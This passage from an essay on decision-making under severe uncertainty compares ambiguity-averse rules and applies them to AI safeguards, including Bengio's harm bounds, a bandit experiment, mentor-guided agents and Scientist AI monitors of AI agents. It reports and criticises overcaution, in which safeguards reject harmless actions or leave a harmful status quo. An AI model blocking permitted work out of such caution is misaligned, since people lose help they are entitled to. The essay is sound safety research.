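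The short runs also favour caution. A Bayesian agent learns from one catastrophe that the world is risky, and at a 1% chance per pull, the first catastrophe takes 100 pulls of the trapped lever on average. In a much longer run, an agent that wrongly trusted the lever would therefore have an expected regret of about 960 before it stopped. An agent that always avoids the better lever in a safe world reaches the same regret after 2,400 pulls, and its regret keeps growing.

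## Changing the size of the set or the rule of comparison

Infra-Bayesianism avoids some paralysis by putting a prior over credal sets. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed solutions that don't need such a prior. Some restrict which models the set includes, or make the less plausible ones count for less. Others leave the set unchanged but don't rank actions by their worst cases alone.

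### Models the data cannot tell apart

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a working model and worry only about rivals that would be hard to distinguish from it statistically. They measure the distance of a rival p from the working model q by its *relative entropy*,

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s) / q(s)).

This is the average amount of evidence that one observation would provide against q if p were true. It is zero when the two models agree.

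To decide how much distance is too much, they use a *detection-error probability*. Suppose one of two equally likely models generated the data, and a statistician picks whichever model makes the data more probable. The detection-error probability is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong one. It is one half if the models are identical, and it usually falls towards zero as the data accumulate.

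The working model in the running example gives the failure state F a probability of zero, which makes the relative entropy infinite for every rival that allows F. An agent using this measure would go ahead with the project without considering failure. Suppose instead that the working model gives F a probability of 0.05, and that the agent has records of twenty similar projects.

Suppose a rival model puts the probability of failure at 0.2. The statistician would favour the rival after three or more failures in the records. This would happen about 8% of the time if the working model is right, and the statistician would wrongly favour the working model about 21% of the time if the rival is right. The detection-error probability is the average of these two error rates, about 14%. If the agent keeps every rival with a detection-error probability of at least 10%, the highest probability of failure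 in the set is about 0.23. This is below maximin's threshold of 0.375, so the agent goes ahead. With only five records, the same cut-off would keep rivals with probabilities of failure up to about one half, and a protected agent would stay at home.

The set now shrinks as evidence comes in, which is an improvement on a set whose size depends only on the agent's ignorance. But the agent still has to choose a cut-off, and the choice can change the decision. With twenty records, the agent goes ahead if the cut-off is 5% and stays at home if it is 2%. The econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes a similar complaint about hypothesis tests in medicine, where researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of one kind of error and a 10% to 20% chance of the other. Nothing in the theory of testing justifies these figures, and they don't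 reflect how much patients lose from each kind of error.

The method also relies on past data. A rival model that matches the working model on everything observed so far, but predicts disaster after some untried action, has a detection-error probability of one half however long the record is. Ben-Haim and Demertzis (2015), in *Decision making in times of uncertainty*, point out that most growth forecasts made in 2007 came with confidence bands that turned out to be badly wrong, and that nobody knows in advance when a model is about to fail like this. They also report Christopher Sims's objection that worst-case planning concentrates on the event planners know least about. This objection is close to premise 4 of the dilemma.

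### Penalising distant models

Hansen and Sargent also have a version without a sharp boundary. The agent considers every distribution, but adds a penalty that makes distant ones look less threatening:

value of a = min over p of [EU(a, p) + λ × R(p‖q)].

The number λ measures how much the agent trusts its working model. A lower λ means more fear that the model is wrong.

With a 5% chance of failure under the working model, a protected agent stays home once λ is below about 0.18. At that value, the distribution used to value the project gives failure a probability of 0.82. Twenty records would easily distinguish that distribution from the working model, so Hansen and Sargent's test suggests a higher λ. If the agent wants the distribution it fears to have a detection-error probability of at least 10%, λ must be at least 0.46, and the agent goes ahead with the project. In the exposed case,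 the project beats the hedge until λ falls to about 0.105. So with a λ that fits the records, the agent neither stays home in the protected case nor chooses the hedge in the exposed case.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the rule to an agent that has several serious models and suspects that all of them are wrong. These models are *structured*, meaning that each has some scientific motivation. The agent also considers *unstructured* models, which have no such motivation and only show what could happen if the structured ones are a little off. An action's value is the minimum, over all distributions, of its expected utility plus λ times the distribution's distance from the nearest structured model. Applying Hansen and Sargent's formula to each structured model separately and taking the lowest result gives the same value.

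If λ is infinite, only the structured models count, and the rule is ordinary maximin over them. Such an agent may know that its models are simplifications but doesn't worry about it. For any finite λ, the agent is more cautious. Adding a second structured model, under which the project fails 20% of the time, raises the value of λ below which a protected agent stays at home from about 0.18 to 0.47.

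Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from two preference relations. One ranks an action above another only when it does better under every structured model, after allowing for errors in each, so it leaves many pairs unranked, as Bewley's does. Because the agent has to choose something, the other relation ranks those pairs too, and does so cautiously. The axioms show what kind of agent uses the formula but don't determine λ, just as Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't determine the size of a credal set.

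The penalty also does little to stop improbable catastrophes from determining the agent's choice. It grows with the logarithm of a state's improbability, and the logarithm of a trillion is only about 28. Suppose λ is 1, the working model gives failure a probability of one in a trillion, and failure is worth −30. The expected loss from failure is negligible, but the project's value under the rule is about −2.4, so a protected agent stays at home, as it does whenever failure is worse than about −26. An agent with bounded utilities can avoid this, but an agent that fears a hellscape can't rely on the penalty to limit the influence of far-fetched models.

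### Wider sets for higher stakes

A fixed λ also makes the agent more cautious as the payoffs grow. With the original 5% model and λ = 1, multiplying every payoff by 5.6 is enough to make a protected agent abandon the project, whereas under ordinary maximin such scaling never changes the choice.

Hill thinks that stakes should matter, but that the rule should make the reason explicit. He proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence an agent needs in a belief before relying on it. The agent has a nested family of credal sets. A small set reflects both the judgements the agent is sure of and those it holds with little confidence, while a large set reflects only the ones it is sure of. A separate function selects a set according to the stakes, and the agent then applies maximin or another rule to that set.

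For instance, you may be very confident that the probability of black from the known urn is one half, and only weakly inclined to say the same about the unknown urn. You can act on both judgements when betting a few pence, but you use only the first when your house depends on the bet.

Suppose we multiply every payoff in the running example by t, and the agent uses ε = t/(t + 9). At the original size (t = 1), ε is 0.1 and the agent chooses the project. A protected agent stops choosing the project when t passes 5.4, and an exposed agent switches to the hedge when t passes 225. Hill's rule therefore relieves paralysis and epsilon-comparisons in small decisions but can bring both back in large ones. This seems unfortunate, since few people worry about paralysis over small bets.

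Hill's agent can also make the opposite choices from Soares's friend, who refused each bet but took the pair. The agent accepts each of a hundred small projects, all of which fail if the model fails, when they are offered one at a time. When the same hundred are offered as a package, it uses ε = 100/109, or about 0.92, and refuses.

A strength of Hill's rule is that it separates belief from taste. The nested family represents what the agent believes and how confidently, while the function that selects a set represents how willing the agent is to act on weak evidence. We can therefore tell whether a narrow set reflects knowledge or boldness. Hill criticises penalty rules like Hansen and Sargent's for mixing the two. But under Hill's rule, evidence alone can't justify the boundary that the agent uses for a given decision, because the justification rests partly on taste, and people with the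 same evidence can reasonably differ in taste.

### Averaging the worst and the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that an agent should look at the best case as well. His rule scores an action as

α × (lowest expectation) + (1 − α) × (highest expectation),

where α runs from 0 to 1, and α = 1 is maximin. Returning to the original working model, which gives F no probability, the project's expectations run from 0.8(1 − ε) to 0.8. Its score is therefore

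0.8α(1 − ε) + 0.8(1 − α) = 0.8 − 0.8αε.

The protected null action scores 0.5, so the agent does nothing only if αε exceeds 0.375. An agent with α = 0.3 therefore always acts, however wide its set. In the exposed case, the hedge scores 0.55 − 0.54αε, and the agent buys it only if αε exceeds 25/26, which requires an α above 0.96 even when ε = 1.

Only the product αε matters in these calculations. A very cautious agent with a narrow set can therefore make exactly the same choices as a moderately cautious agent with a wide one, and an observer can't tell from the choices which agent made them. Hill notes that α and the set are generally hard to separate. Any objection to picking ε without evidence also applies to picking α.

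The rule explains some behaviour that maximin can't. Hill mentions that when an urn can hold ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn. If your set allows every mixture, a bet on one colour from the unknown urn scores 1 − α. With ten colours, the known urn gives you a 0.1 chance of winning, so you prefer the unknown urn when α is below 0.9. With two colours, you prefer the known urn when α is above 0.5, so any α between 0.5 and 0.9 yields both preferences.

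Unfortunately, looking at the best case lets in far-fetched hopes along with far-fetched fears. Add a third state, in which a lottery ticket pays 1,000, and let the ticket be worth 0 in M and F. Suppose the agent is nearly certain of its model, with ε = 0.1, and very cautious, with α = 0.9. The ticket scores

0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10,

and the project scores about 0.73. The agent buys the ticket, although the working model gives the winning state no probability at all. So if payoffs are unbounded, the Hurwicz rule replaces paralysis with something like Pascal's mugging.

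### Minimising the largest regret

Under *minimax regret*, the agent picks the action whose largest regret over the set of distributions is smallest. An action's regret under a given distribution is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best available action.

In the protected case, the project is the best action as long as the probability x of failure is at most 0.375, so it has no regret there. Above that, doing nothing is best, and the project's regret is

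0.5 − 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8x − 0.3,

which reaches 0.8ε − 0.3 at the edge of the set. Doing nothing has its largest regret at x = 0, where the agent gives up 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The agent therefore moves from the project to doing nothing when 0.8ε − 0.3 > 0.3, that is, when ε is above 0.75. Maximin gives up at half that value.

| Action | Protected, ε = 0.5 | Protected, ε = 0.8 | Protected, ε = 1 | Exposed, ε = 1 |
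|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project (A) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Hedge (G) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (N) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the exposed case, the agent chooses the project even at ε = 1, because the project can be at most 0.01 worse than the hedge. The agent's errors don't change this choice. If the hedge were really worth 0.11 after a failure, the largest value consistent with errors of 0.05, the project's largest regret would be 0.11, still well below the hedge's. This rule captures Hubin's idea that an agent should prefer an option with little to lose and much to gain, and it doesn't require a probability for the working model.

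Near-ties can still occur elsewhere. At ε = 0.76 in the protected case, the largest regret is 0.308 for the project and 0.3 for doing nothing. These regrets occur in different states, so a mistake about which is larger could leave the agent worse off by 0.3 or more.

The result also depends on how regret is defined. The calculation above compares actions under each distribution. If the agent instead compares each outcome with the best outcome in the state that occurs, and then averages the differences, the project's largest regret is 0.5ε and the threshold is 0.6. The two definitions give the same result at ε = 1.

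### Treatments with unknown effects

Manski has done the most to bring minimax regret into policy analysis. He considers a planner who must choose between an old and a new treatment without sample data. The planner knows only that the average outcome under each lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and that either treatment might be better.

If everyone has to receive the same treatment, maximin picks the treatment with the higher L and ignores the upper limits. Minimax regret picks the old treatment if

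U(new) − L(old) < U(old) − L(new),

and the new one if the inequality goes the other way. Each side is the most that the planner could lose by choosing the wrong treatment.

A bigger difference appears if the planner can divide the population. Maximin still gives everyone the same treatment. Minimax regret gives the new treatment to a share of

[U(new) − L(old)] / ([U(new) − L(old)] + [U(old) − L(new)]).

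In the protected case at ε = 1, the null action is worth 0.5 for certain and the project is worth between 0 and 0.8. An agent that could carry out part of the project would put 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5% of its resources into it. Its largest regret would be about 0.19, compared with 0.3 for doing nothing. At ε = 0.5, the share rises to 75%. As long as the project could turn out better than the status quo, the agent always puts something into it. Manski compares splitting resources this way to not putting all your eggs in one basket.

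Dividing patients between treatments isn't always possible, as when there is only one patient. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) considers a clinician choosing between a treatment of known value U and an alternative worth 1 − p, where p is an unknown probability. It shows that if p could be anything from 0 to 1, minimax regret selects the known treatment when U is at least one half. Maximin would select it for any U above 0, because the alternative could be worthless.

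The rules also treat evidence differently. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) reports that in randomised trials with equal-sized groups, minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better. Maximin ignores the trial, as Savage complained it could. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves a more general version of the maximin result for data that can't settle which option is better. If the status quo can perform at its worst in a state where it is still the better option, then keeping it regardless of the data is optimal under maximin.

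They add that every decision rule is typically optimal under maximin when both options have unknown values and either could be arbitrarily bad. These results resemble the two horns of the dilemma.

A different weakness of minimax regret in these problems is that it may have infinitely many solutions. In an example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, a government wants to know whether a policy would work in its country but has estimates only from other countries. It assumes that the effects in two countries can't differ by more than a fixed multiple of how dissimilar the countries are. If this limit is large compared with the sampling error, the best rules depend only on the estimate from the most similar country, and for some estimates they give the policy to only part of the population.

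In Montiel Olea and colleagues' numerical example, if the most similar country's estimate is 20, one optimal rule gives the policy to everyone and another gives it to about 92% of the population. Both rules have the same maximum regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the optimal rule that divides the population least often, on the practical grounds that governments dislike treating similar people differently.

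When the data contain no information about the effect, any rule that treats half the population on average minimises the largest regret, including rules that use the irrelevant data as a coin toss. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that if regret is squared before it is averaged, only the rule that treats exactly half the population remains optimal. The planner's recommendation is then unique, but only because of the choice to square regret.

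### Options that nobody chooses

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can rank two options differently depending on what else is available. An agent that follows this rule might choose one option from a list of four, then switch to another when an option it had not chosen is removed.

In the exposed case, for example, the agent prefers the project to the hedge by a wide margin at ε = 1. Suppose someone now offers an insurance policy worth 0 if the model holds and 0.3 if it fails.

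| Action | Regret if the model holds | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hedge | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Insurance | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The agent doesn't buy the insurance, but a difference of 0.01, well within its margin of error, now leads it to buy the hedge instead of choosing the project. Adding a single unwanted option has brought back the epsilon-comparison that minimax regret seemed to remove.

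Manski replies that consistency across menus matters only because of the welfare an agent may lose by violating it, and that minimax regret never forces the agent to choose a dominated option. This answers the charge of irrationality, and it seems natural to regret a failure more when you could have insured against it. But the reply doesn't help an agent that can't list all its options. Such an agent may overlook the insurance, just as it may overlook a way for its model to fail, and either omission can change its choice.

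Kosoy has remarked that minimising regret reduces to maximin if an agent's hypotheses may depend on its utility function. The reduction works by subtracting the highest value available in each state from every action's value in that state. In the exposed case without the insurance, the project then gets 0 if the model holds and −0.01 if it fails, while the hedge gets −0.25 and 0. These numbers are the regrets with a minus sign, so maximin picks the project, which has the smaller maximum regret. An agent can therefore minimise regret with maximin if its hypotheses adjust how much it can gain or lose in each state. To do this, the hypotheses must refer to what the agent values and which actions it has.

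### A probability distribution over models

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005 that the agent should have probabilities for its models after all, but should dislike uncertainty about which model is right. Under their *smooth ambiguity* rule, the agent calculates an action's expected utility under each model p, transforms the result with a function φ, and averages using a weight μ(p) for each model:

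value of a = Σ μ(p) × φ(EU(a, p)).

If φ is a straight line, this is expected utility. If φ curves downwards, so that gains add less and less, the agent prefers actions that do similarly well under all its models. Suppose the probability of black in the unknown urn is 0.3 or 0.7, with equal weight, and φ is the square root. A bet on either black or white is then worth as much to the agent as a certain 0.479, which is less than the 0.5 from the known urn. The rule therefore produces Ellsberg's pattern without taking a minimum over the set.

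In the running example, suppose the agent has two models, and the project is sure to succeed under the first and sure to fail under the second. The agent gives up the project when the weight on the second model exceeds a threshold, which the table gives for three choices of φ.

| φ(y) | Protected: does nothing above | Exposed: buys the hedge above |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0.375 | 0.962 |
| √y | 0.209 | 0.604 |
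| 1 − e^(−2y) | 0.208 | 0.869 |

Because the rule weights the models, a disastrous model no longer determines the choice merely by being in the set. But the choice of φ can make epsilon-comparisons *more* common. The square root rises so steeply near zero that it turns the hedge's advantage of 0.01 into 0.1, and an exposed agent then buys the hedge at a weight of only 0.61. The third function leads to almost the same caution in the protected case, but under it the exposed agent keeps the project until the weight is about 0.87. An agent that chose φ according to how much certainty it wanted before leaving a safe status quo couldn't tell these two functions apart.

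The rule also needs a prior over models, μ, which may be no easier for an agent to justify than a prior over states. Hill also objects that the rule attributes the preference for the known urn to φ, which is a matter of taste, when people prefer that urn because they have better evidence about it, which is a matter of belief. The rule represents beliefs by ordinary probabilities. It separates beliefs from tastes, as Hill's own rule does, but arguably treats the weight of evidence as part of taste when it should be part of belief.

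### Settling for good enough

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim calls one danger of severe uncertainty *epistemic paralysis*. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, he illustrates it with John Locke's remark about a man who won't use his legs but sits still and perishes because he has no wings. His *info-gap* theory, a form of *robust satisficing*, replaces the question of which action is best with the question of which one will still be good enough if the model is badly wrong.

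The agent starts with its best estimates and some measure of how far off they might be. In an example from Ben-Haim and Demertzis, a bank estimates that a borrower's probability of default is 0.02, with an error of 0.07 or more. The bank doesn't know the largest possible error, so it considers larger and larger sets around its estimates. It also decides on the lowest expected return it can accept. The *robustness* of a loan portfolio is the size of the largest set in which the portfolio always meets that requirement, and the bank picks the most robust portfolio.

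In the running example, the size of the set is ε. The project meets a requirement r as long as 0.8(1 − ε) is at least r, so its robustness is 1 − r/0.8. The table gives the robustness of each option, with a dash where the option does not meet the requirement even if the working model is right.

| Requirement | Project | Hedge | Nothing, protected | Nothing, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 1 | 0.96 |
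| 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.093 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.363 | 0.074 | – | – |

The main attraction of the theory is that the agent doesn't have to know how wide its set should be. Its requirement determines its choice instead. In the exposed case, the project is the most robust option for any requirement above about 0.031, and the tiny difference between the hedge and the project matters only to an agent that requires less than that. In the protected case, an agent that needs no more than the status quo provides stays at home, while one that needs even slightly more goes ahead, although it has learned nothing new about the project.

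Ben-Haim regards this as a virtue. If an innovation looks better than current practice but is much less certain, he thinks the right choice depends on whether current practice is good enough. That's convincing when something outside the decision sets the requirement, such as a bank's debts or a regulator's maximum failure rate. Where nothing fixes the requirement, an agent that asks for 0.5 and one that asks for 0.51 make opposite choices for no good reason. Ben-Haim and Demertzis acknowledge that both info-gap and worst-case planning require a judgement in advance. In info-gap planning, the agent must judge the worst outcome it can tolerate, while in worst-case planning it must judge the worst that could happen.

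Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad have asked whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people tacitly bring in probabilities. Ben-Haim's defence of the theory gives some reason to suspect this. He argues that robust choices are often the best bets for meeting a requirement, and cites evidence that foraging animals and financial markets follow such strategies. But if the agent has no idea how probable the different errors are, it can't assume that meeting its requirement throughout a larger set makes success more likely. The sets also grow outwards from the working model's estimates. If those estimates are far from the truth, an action can tolerate large errors in most directions and still fail in the direction of the actual error.

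Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an agent should be satisfied with an outcome that is only good enough. At a requirement of 0.5, the protected null action has perfect robustness, and the extra 0.3 the project would earn if the model holds has no weight.

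## AI safeguards that reject any action a plausible model condemns

AI designers may have the kind of external requirement that suits robust satisficing, since they can set a limit on the probability of serious harm and build a safeguard that blocks any action exceeding it. But the safeguard needs an estimate of that probability, and models that fit the evidence may give very different estimates. If the safeguard rejects any action that even one of these models puts over the limit, Leake's worry that a cautious AI would always pick the null action becomes a practical problem.

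The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a cautious rule in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post from February 2024. The AI considers every hypothesis that is plausible given its data, and rejects an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the true hypothesis is among them and predicts major harm, the AI rejects the action even if it looks safe under every other hypothesis.

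Like the strong precautionary principles that Sunstein criticised, this rule can forbid every action. Once a hypothesis counts as plausible, its probability also makes no difference to the rule's verdict. Suppose the agent in the running example gives its model a 5% chance of failing, treats that possibility as plausible, and regards a failed project as a major harm. The rule then forbids the project. A maximin agent with ε = 0.05 would go ahead, because the project's lower expectation is still 0.76.

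### What the bounds guarantee

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn the rule into mathematical bounds. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. The others may outvote that expert, but the committee never underestimates the danger if it always adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives.

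In the paper, the committee is a finite or countably infinite list of theories. The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior probability.

The first bound applies to independent observations from one fixed distribution. For each theory, the safeguard multiplies the theory's posterior probability (its probability given the data) by the action's probability of harm under that theory. The theory with the highest product is the cautious theory, and the safeguard uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate.

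With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. A rival can then have a higher product of posterior and harm probability only if it assigns harm a higher probability, so the safeguard's estimate is at least as high as the true probability. Before that point, the estimate can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.3 and gives harm a probability of 0.5, while a rival has a posterior of 0.6 and gives harm a probability of 0.3. The products are 0.15 and 0.18, so the safeguard uses the rival's estimate of 0.3, which is below the true probability of 0.5.

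Because the safeguard relies on the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, a far-fetched theory can most easily block the actions that are safest according to every credible theory. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.9 and gives harm a probability of one in a billion, while a rival with a posterior of one in a million gives harm a probability of 1. The rival's product is about a thousand times as large, so the safeguard treats harm as certain and blocks the action. More data usually lowers the posterior of such a theory, but not if its predictions are wrong only for actions that nobody has tried.

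The second bound drops the assumption of independent observations, which rarely holds for an agent whose own actions affect what it sees. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never drops below δ times its prior.

The safeguard ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.

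If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm assigned by any of the theories kept is never below the true probability of harm.

The condition on α can be very demanding. If the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and the designer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 20,000 can block an action. Under a prior over programs, each extra bit in the true theory's program halves the permitted α. The designer also doesn't know which theory is true, so choosing α requires guessing the true theory's prior.

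Both bounds only prevent underestimates of harm, so a safeguard that gave every action a harm probability of 1 would satisfy them. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems because, however much data there is, simple theories that fit it may still predict harm from harmless actions. Another open problem is how to use theories that explain only part of the data, so that the prior needn't include a correct model of everything. Infra-Bayesian guarantees are one attempt to do without such a model.

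### The exploding bandit

The 2024 paper tests the safeguards in a simulated bandit with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add 1 to the lever's average reward. The agent knows the features but not the list, and starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable. It favours levers with higher expected rewards. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the levers with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

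A safeguard blocks a lever if its estimate of the chance of an explosion is above a limit C. Bengio and colleagues compared safeguards based on their two bounds with one that averages the chance of an explosion over all theories and one that is given the true theory. They plotted the average deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes.

| Safeguard | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Almost none when C is small, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
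| Average over theories | None when C is small, many when C is larger | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Second bound, α near 1 | Many, because it rarely blocks a lever | Higher up to a point, then lower as early deaths cut episodes short |
| Second bound, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost every lever |
| First bound | Few | Low, much like the second bound with α near 0 |

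Even a safeguard that uses the true theory can't prevent deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each pull separately. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is about 93%.

For intermediate values of α, the second bound performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear advantage for letting individual theories block actions. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001, where the safeguard blocks almost everything.

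At larger values of α, the safeguard still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe levers. For levers with a 50% chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the danger. A safeguard can therefore exceed the guarantee overall and still fail on the actions that matter most.

If the safeguard blocks every lever, the episode ends and the agent loses only the rewards it might have earned. This is the protected case of the running example, so the experiment doesn't measure any other harm that inaction could cause.

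### When doing nothing causes harm

A commenter on Bengio's post objected that doing nothing can also cause harm. In a trolley problem, where pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, an AI that rejected every harmful action would never pull the lever. If the rule also applied to doing nothing, the AI would have no permitted option.

The commenter considered comparing the world with and without the AI's intervention, but thought this would still favour inaction too much. A made-up numerical example of an AI deciding whether to act in an emergency shows why.

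| | Posterior | Harm if the AI acts | Harm if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.9 | 1% | 30% |
| Second theory | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 27.5% |

Acting reduces the average probability of harm from 27.5% to 1.9%. But if the AI must reject any action that increases harm under at least one plausible theory, it must reject this one because of the second theory. The AI then keeps to the status quo, as Bewley's agent does, even though the status quo here is dangerous.

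Another commenter replied that an AI you can't put in charge of a burning airplane may still be useful. It could invent technology or help design a better and safer successor without making decisions in seconds. This is a good answer as long as people choose the AI's tasks with this limitation in mind. It works less well if the AI already runs many things because, as a further commenter pointed out, stopping work could then do harm.

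The same commenter also warned that if the AI does nothing useful, its programmer will probably keep making it less cautious until it does, perhaps reasoning that all the *likely* hypotheses predict no major harm. In the bandit experiment, this would mean raising α or C. The final setting would then depend on how much caution the programmer would tolerate, and the original guarantee might no longer hold.

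A better safeguard can't always avoid blocking harmless actions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text and a program that decides which texts to let through. Such a program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, blocking every forbidden text means also blocking infinitely many permitted ones. (If there were only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of exceptions and get the missing algorithm.)

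The result doesn't show how often a safeguard errs in practice, since an infinite set of texts might never come up. But the paper notes that a guardrail that prevents every unsafe output could still create risk through what it excludes. For instance, a medical system that refuses to describe an overdose may leave someone without the information needed to treat one.

### Asking a mentor

An earlier design by Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, lets an idealised agent hand a decision to a *mentor*, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, instead of acting or staying idle.

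The agent ranks its models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It then applies maximin to these models alone. Suppose the agent in the protected case gives its working model a probability of 0.93 and failure 0.07. With β = 0.9, it considers only the working model and values the project at 0.8. With β = 0.95, it also includes failure, so the project's worst-case value drops to 0 and doing nothing is better.

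The agent decides whether to ask for help by drawing a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero.

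Suppose that, in the protected case with β = 0.95, the agent is sure the mentor would choose the project and draws its margin uniformly from 0 to 2. The project beats doing nothing by 0.3 under the working model, so the agent asks the mentor with probability 0.93 × 0.15, or about 14%. In the exposed case, the agent's best worst-case value is the hedge's 0.01, and the probability rises to about 37%. So the agent sometimes asks for help instead of settling the choice by a difference of 0.01.

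Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are among the agent's models. The mentor also helps with a problem that Leike and Hutter found in AIXI, where an agent avoids an action because it wrongly expects harm, and so never learns that it was wrong. If the mentor takes that action, the agent sees what happens.

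The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. It covers any such event that is simple enough for the agent's class of models to recognise, even if the designers can't define it. Let w be the prior weight of the true model, and let c × w be the prior weight of a copy in which the event leads to zero reward forever. Then

probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

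Until the event happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can distinguish them. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The copy resembles the hell that paralysed AIXI under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here it keeps the agent safe.

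The guarantee can require a β very close to 1. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If w rises to 0.5, a β of 0.99975 is enough.

As β rises, the agent avoids more kinds of unprecedented event, good or bad. A model in which reward falls to zero forever after the first cure for a disease fits the evidence just as well as a model in which this happens after the first reactor explosion. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent takes only actions the mentor might take, as long as the agent's models can recognise actions the mentor would never take.

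The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever β is. It can choose better among the actions the mentor might take, but a high β discourages it from trying any others.

The agent can also ask for help when every option looks terrible, but this works only if the mentor is available in time and knows what to do. The agent is guaranteed to match the mentor only in the long run, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. Their agent can't be run in practice unless its class of models is very simple. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 finding that extreme worst-case learning did more harm than good.

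The second bound in the 2024 paper is based on a variant of a theorem from later work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda on imitation learning. The 2024 paper also suggests using a mentor to limit overcaution.

### Scientist AI

Bengio has since built a larger programme on cautious prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without having its own goals. One intended use is to help people build more advanced AI safely. Bengio's *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) also recommends using such systems to monitor and restrain AI agents. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said building honesty into AI would make it safe.

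Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to train a predictor to estimate how probable a statement is given the data, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A safeguard then uses the predictor to estimate how much a proposed answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It measures this increase in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

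The predictor in this safeguard gives one probability, averaged over theories and weighted by how probable each one is, so a plausible theory can no longer block an action on its own. The design therefore depends more on a single prior than Bengio's original rule did. In the emergency example, the safeguard would let the AI act, because the average risk is lower if it does.

Log-odds make the safeguard strict about small risks. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.70, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% increases them by only 0.04. To avoid infinite values, the paper sets a floor on the probabilities, and for very improbable harms the choice of floor can determine whether the safeguard rejects an answer. Going from one in a billion to one in a million adds about 6.9 to the log-odds if the floor is one in a billion, but nothing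 if the floor is one in a million. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, so without a suitable floor the safeguard would make epsilon-comparisons.

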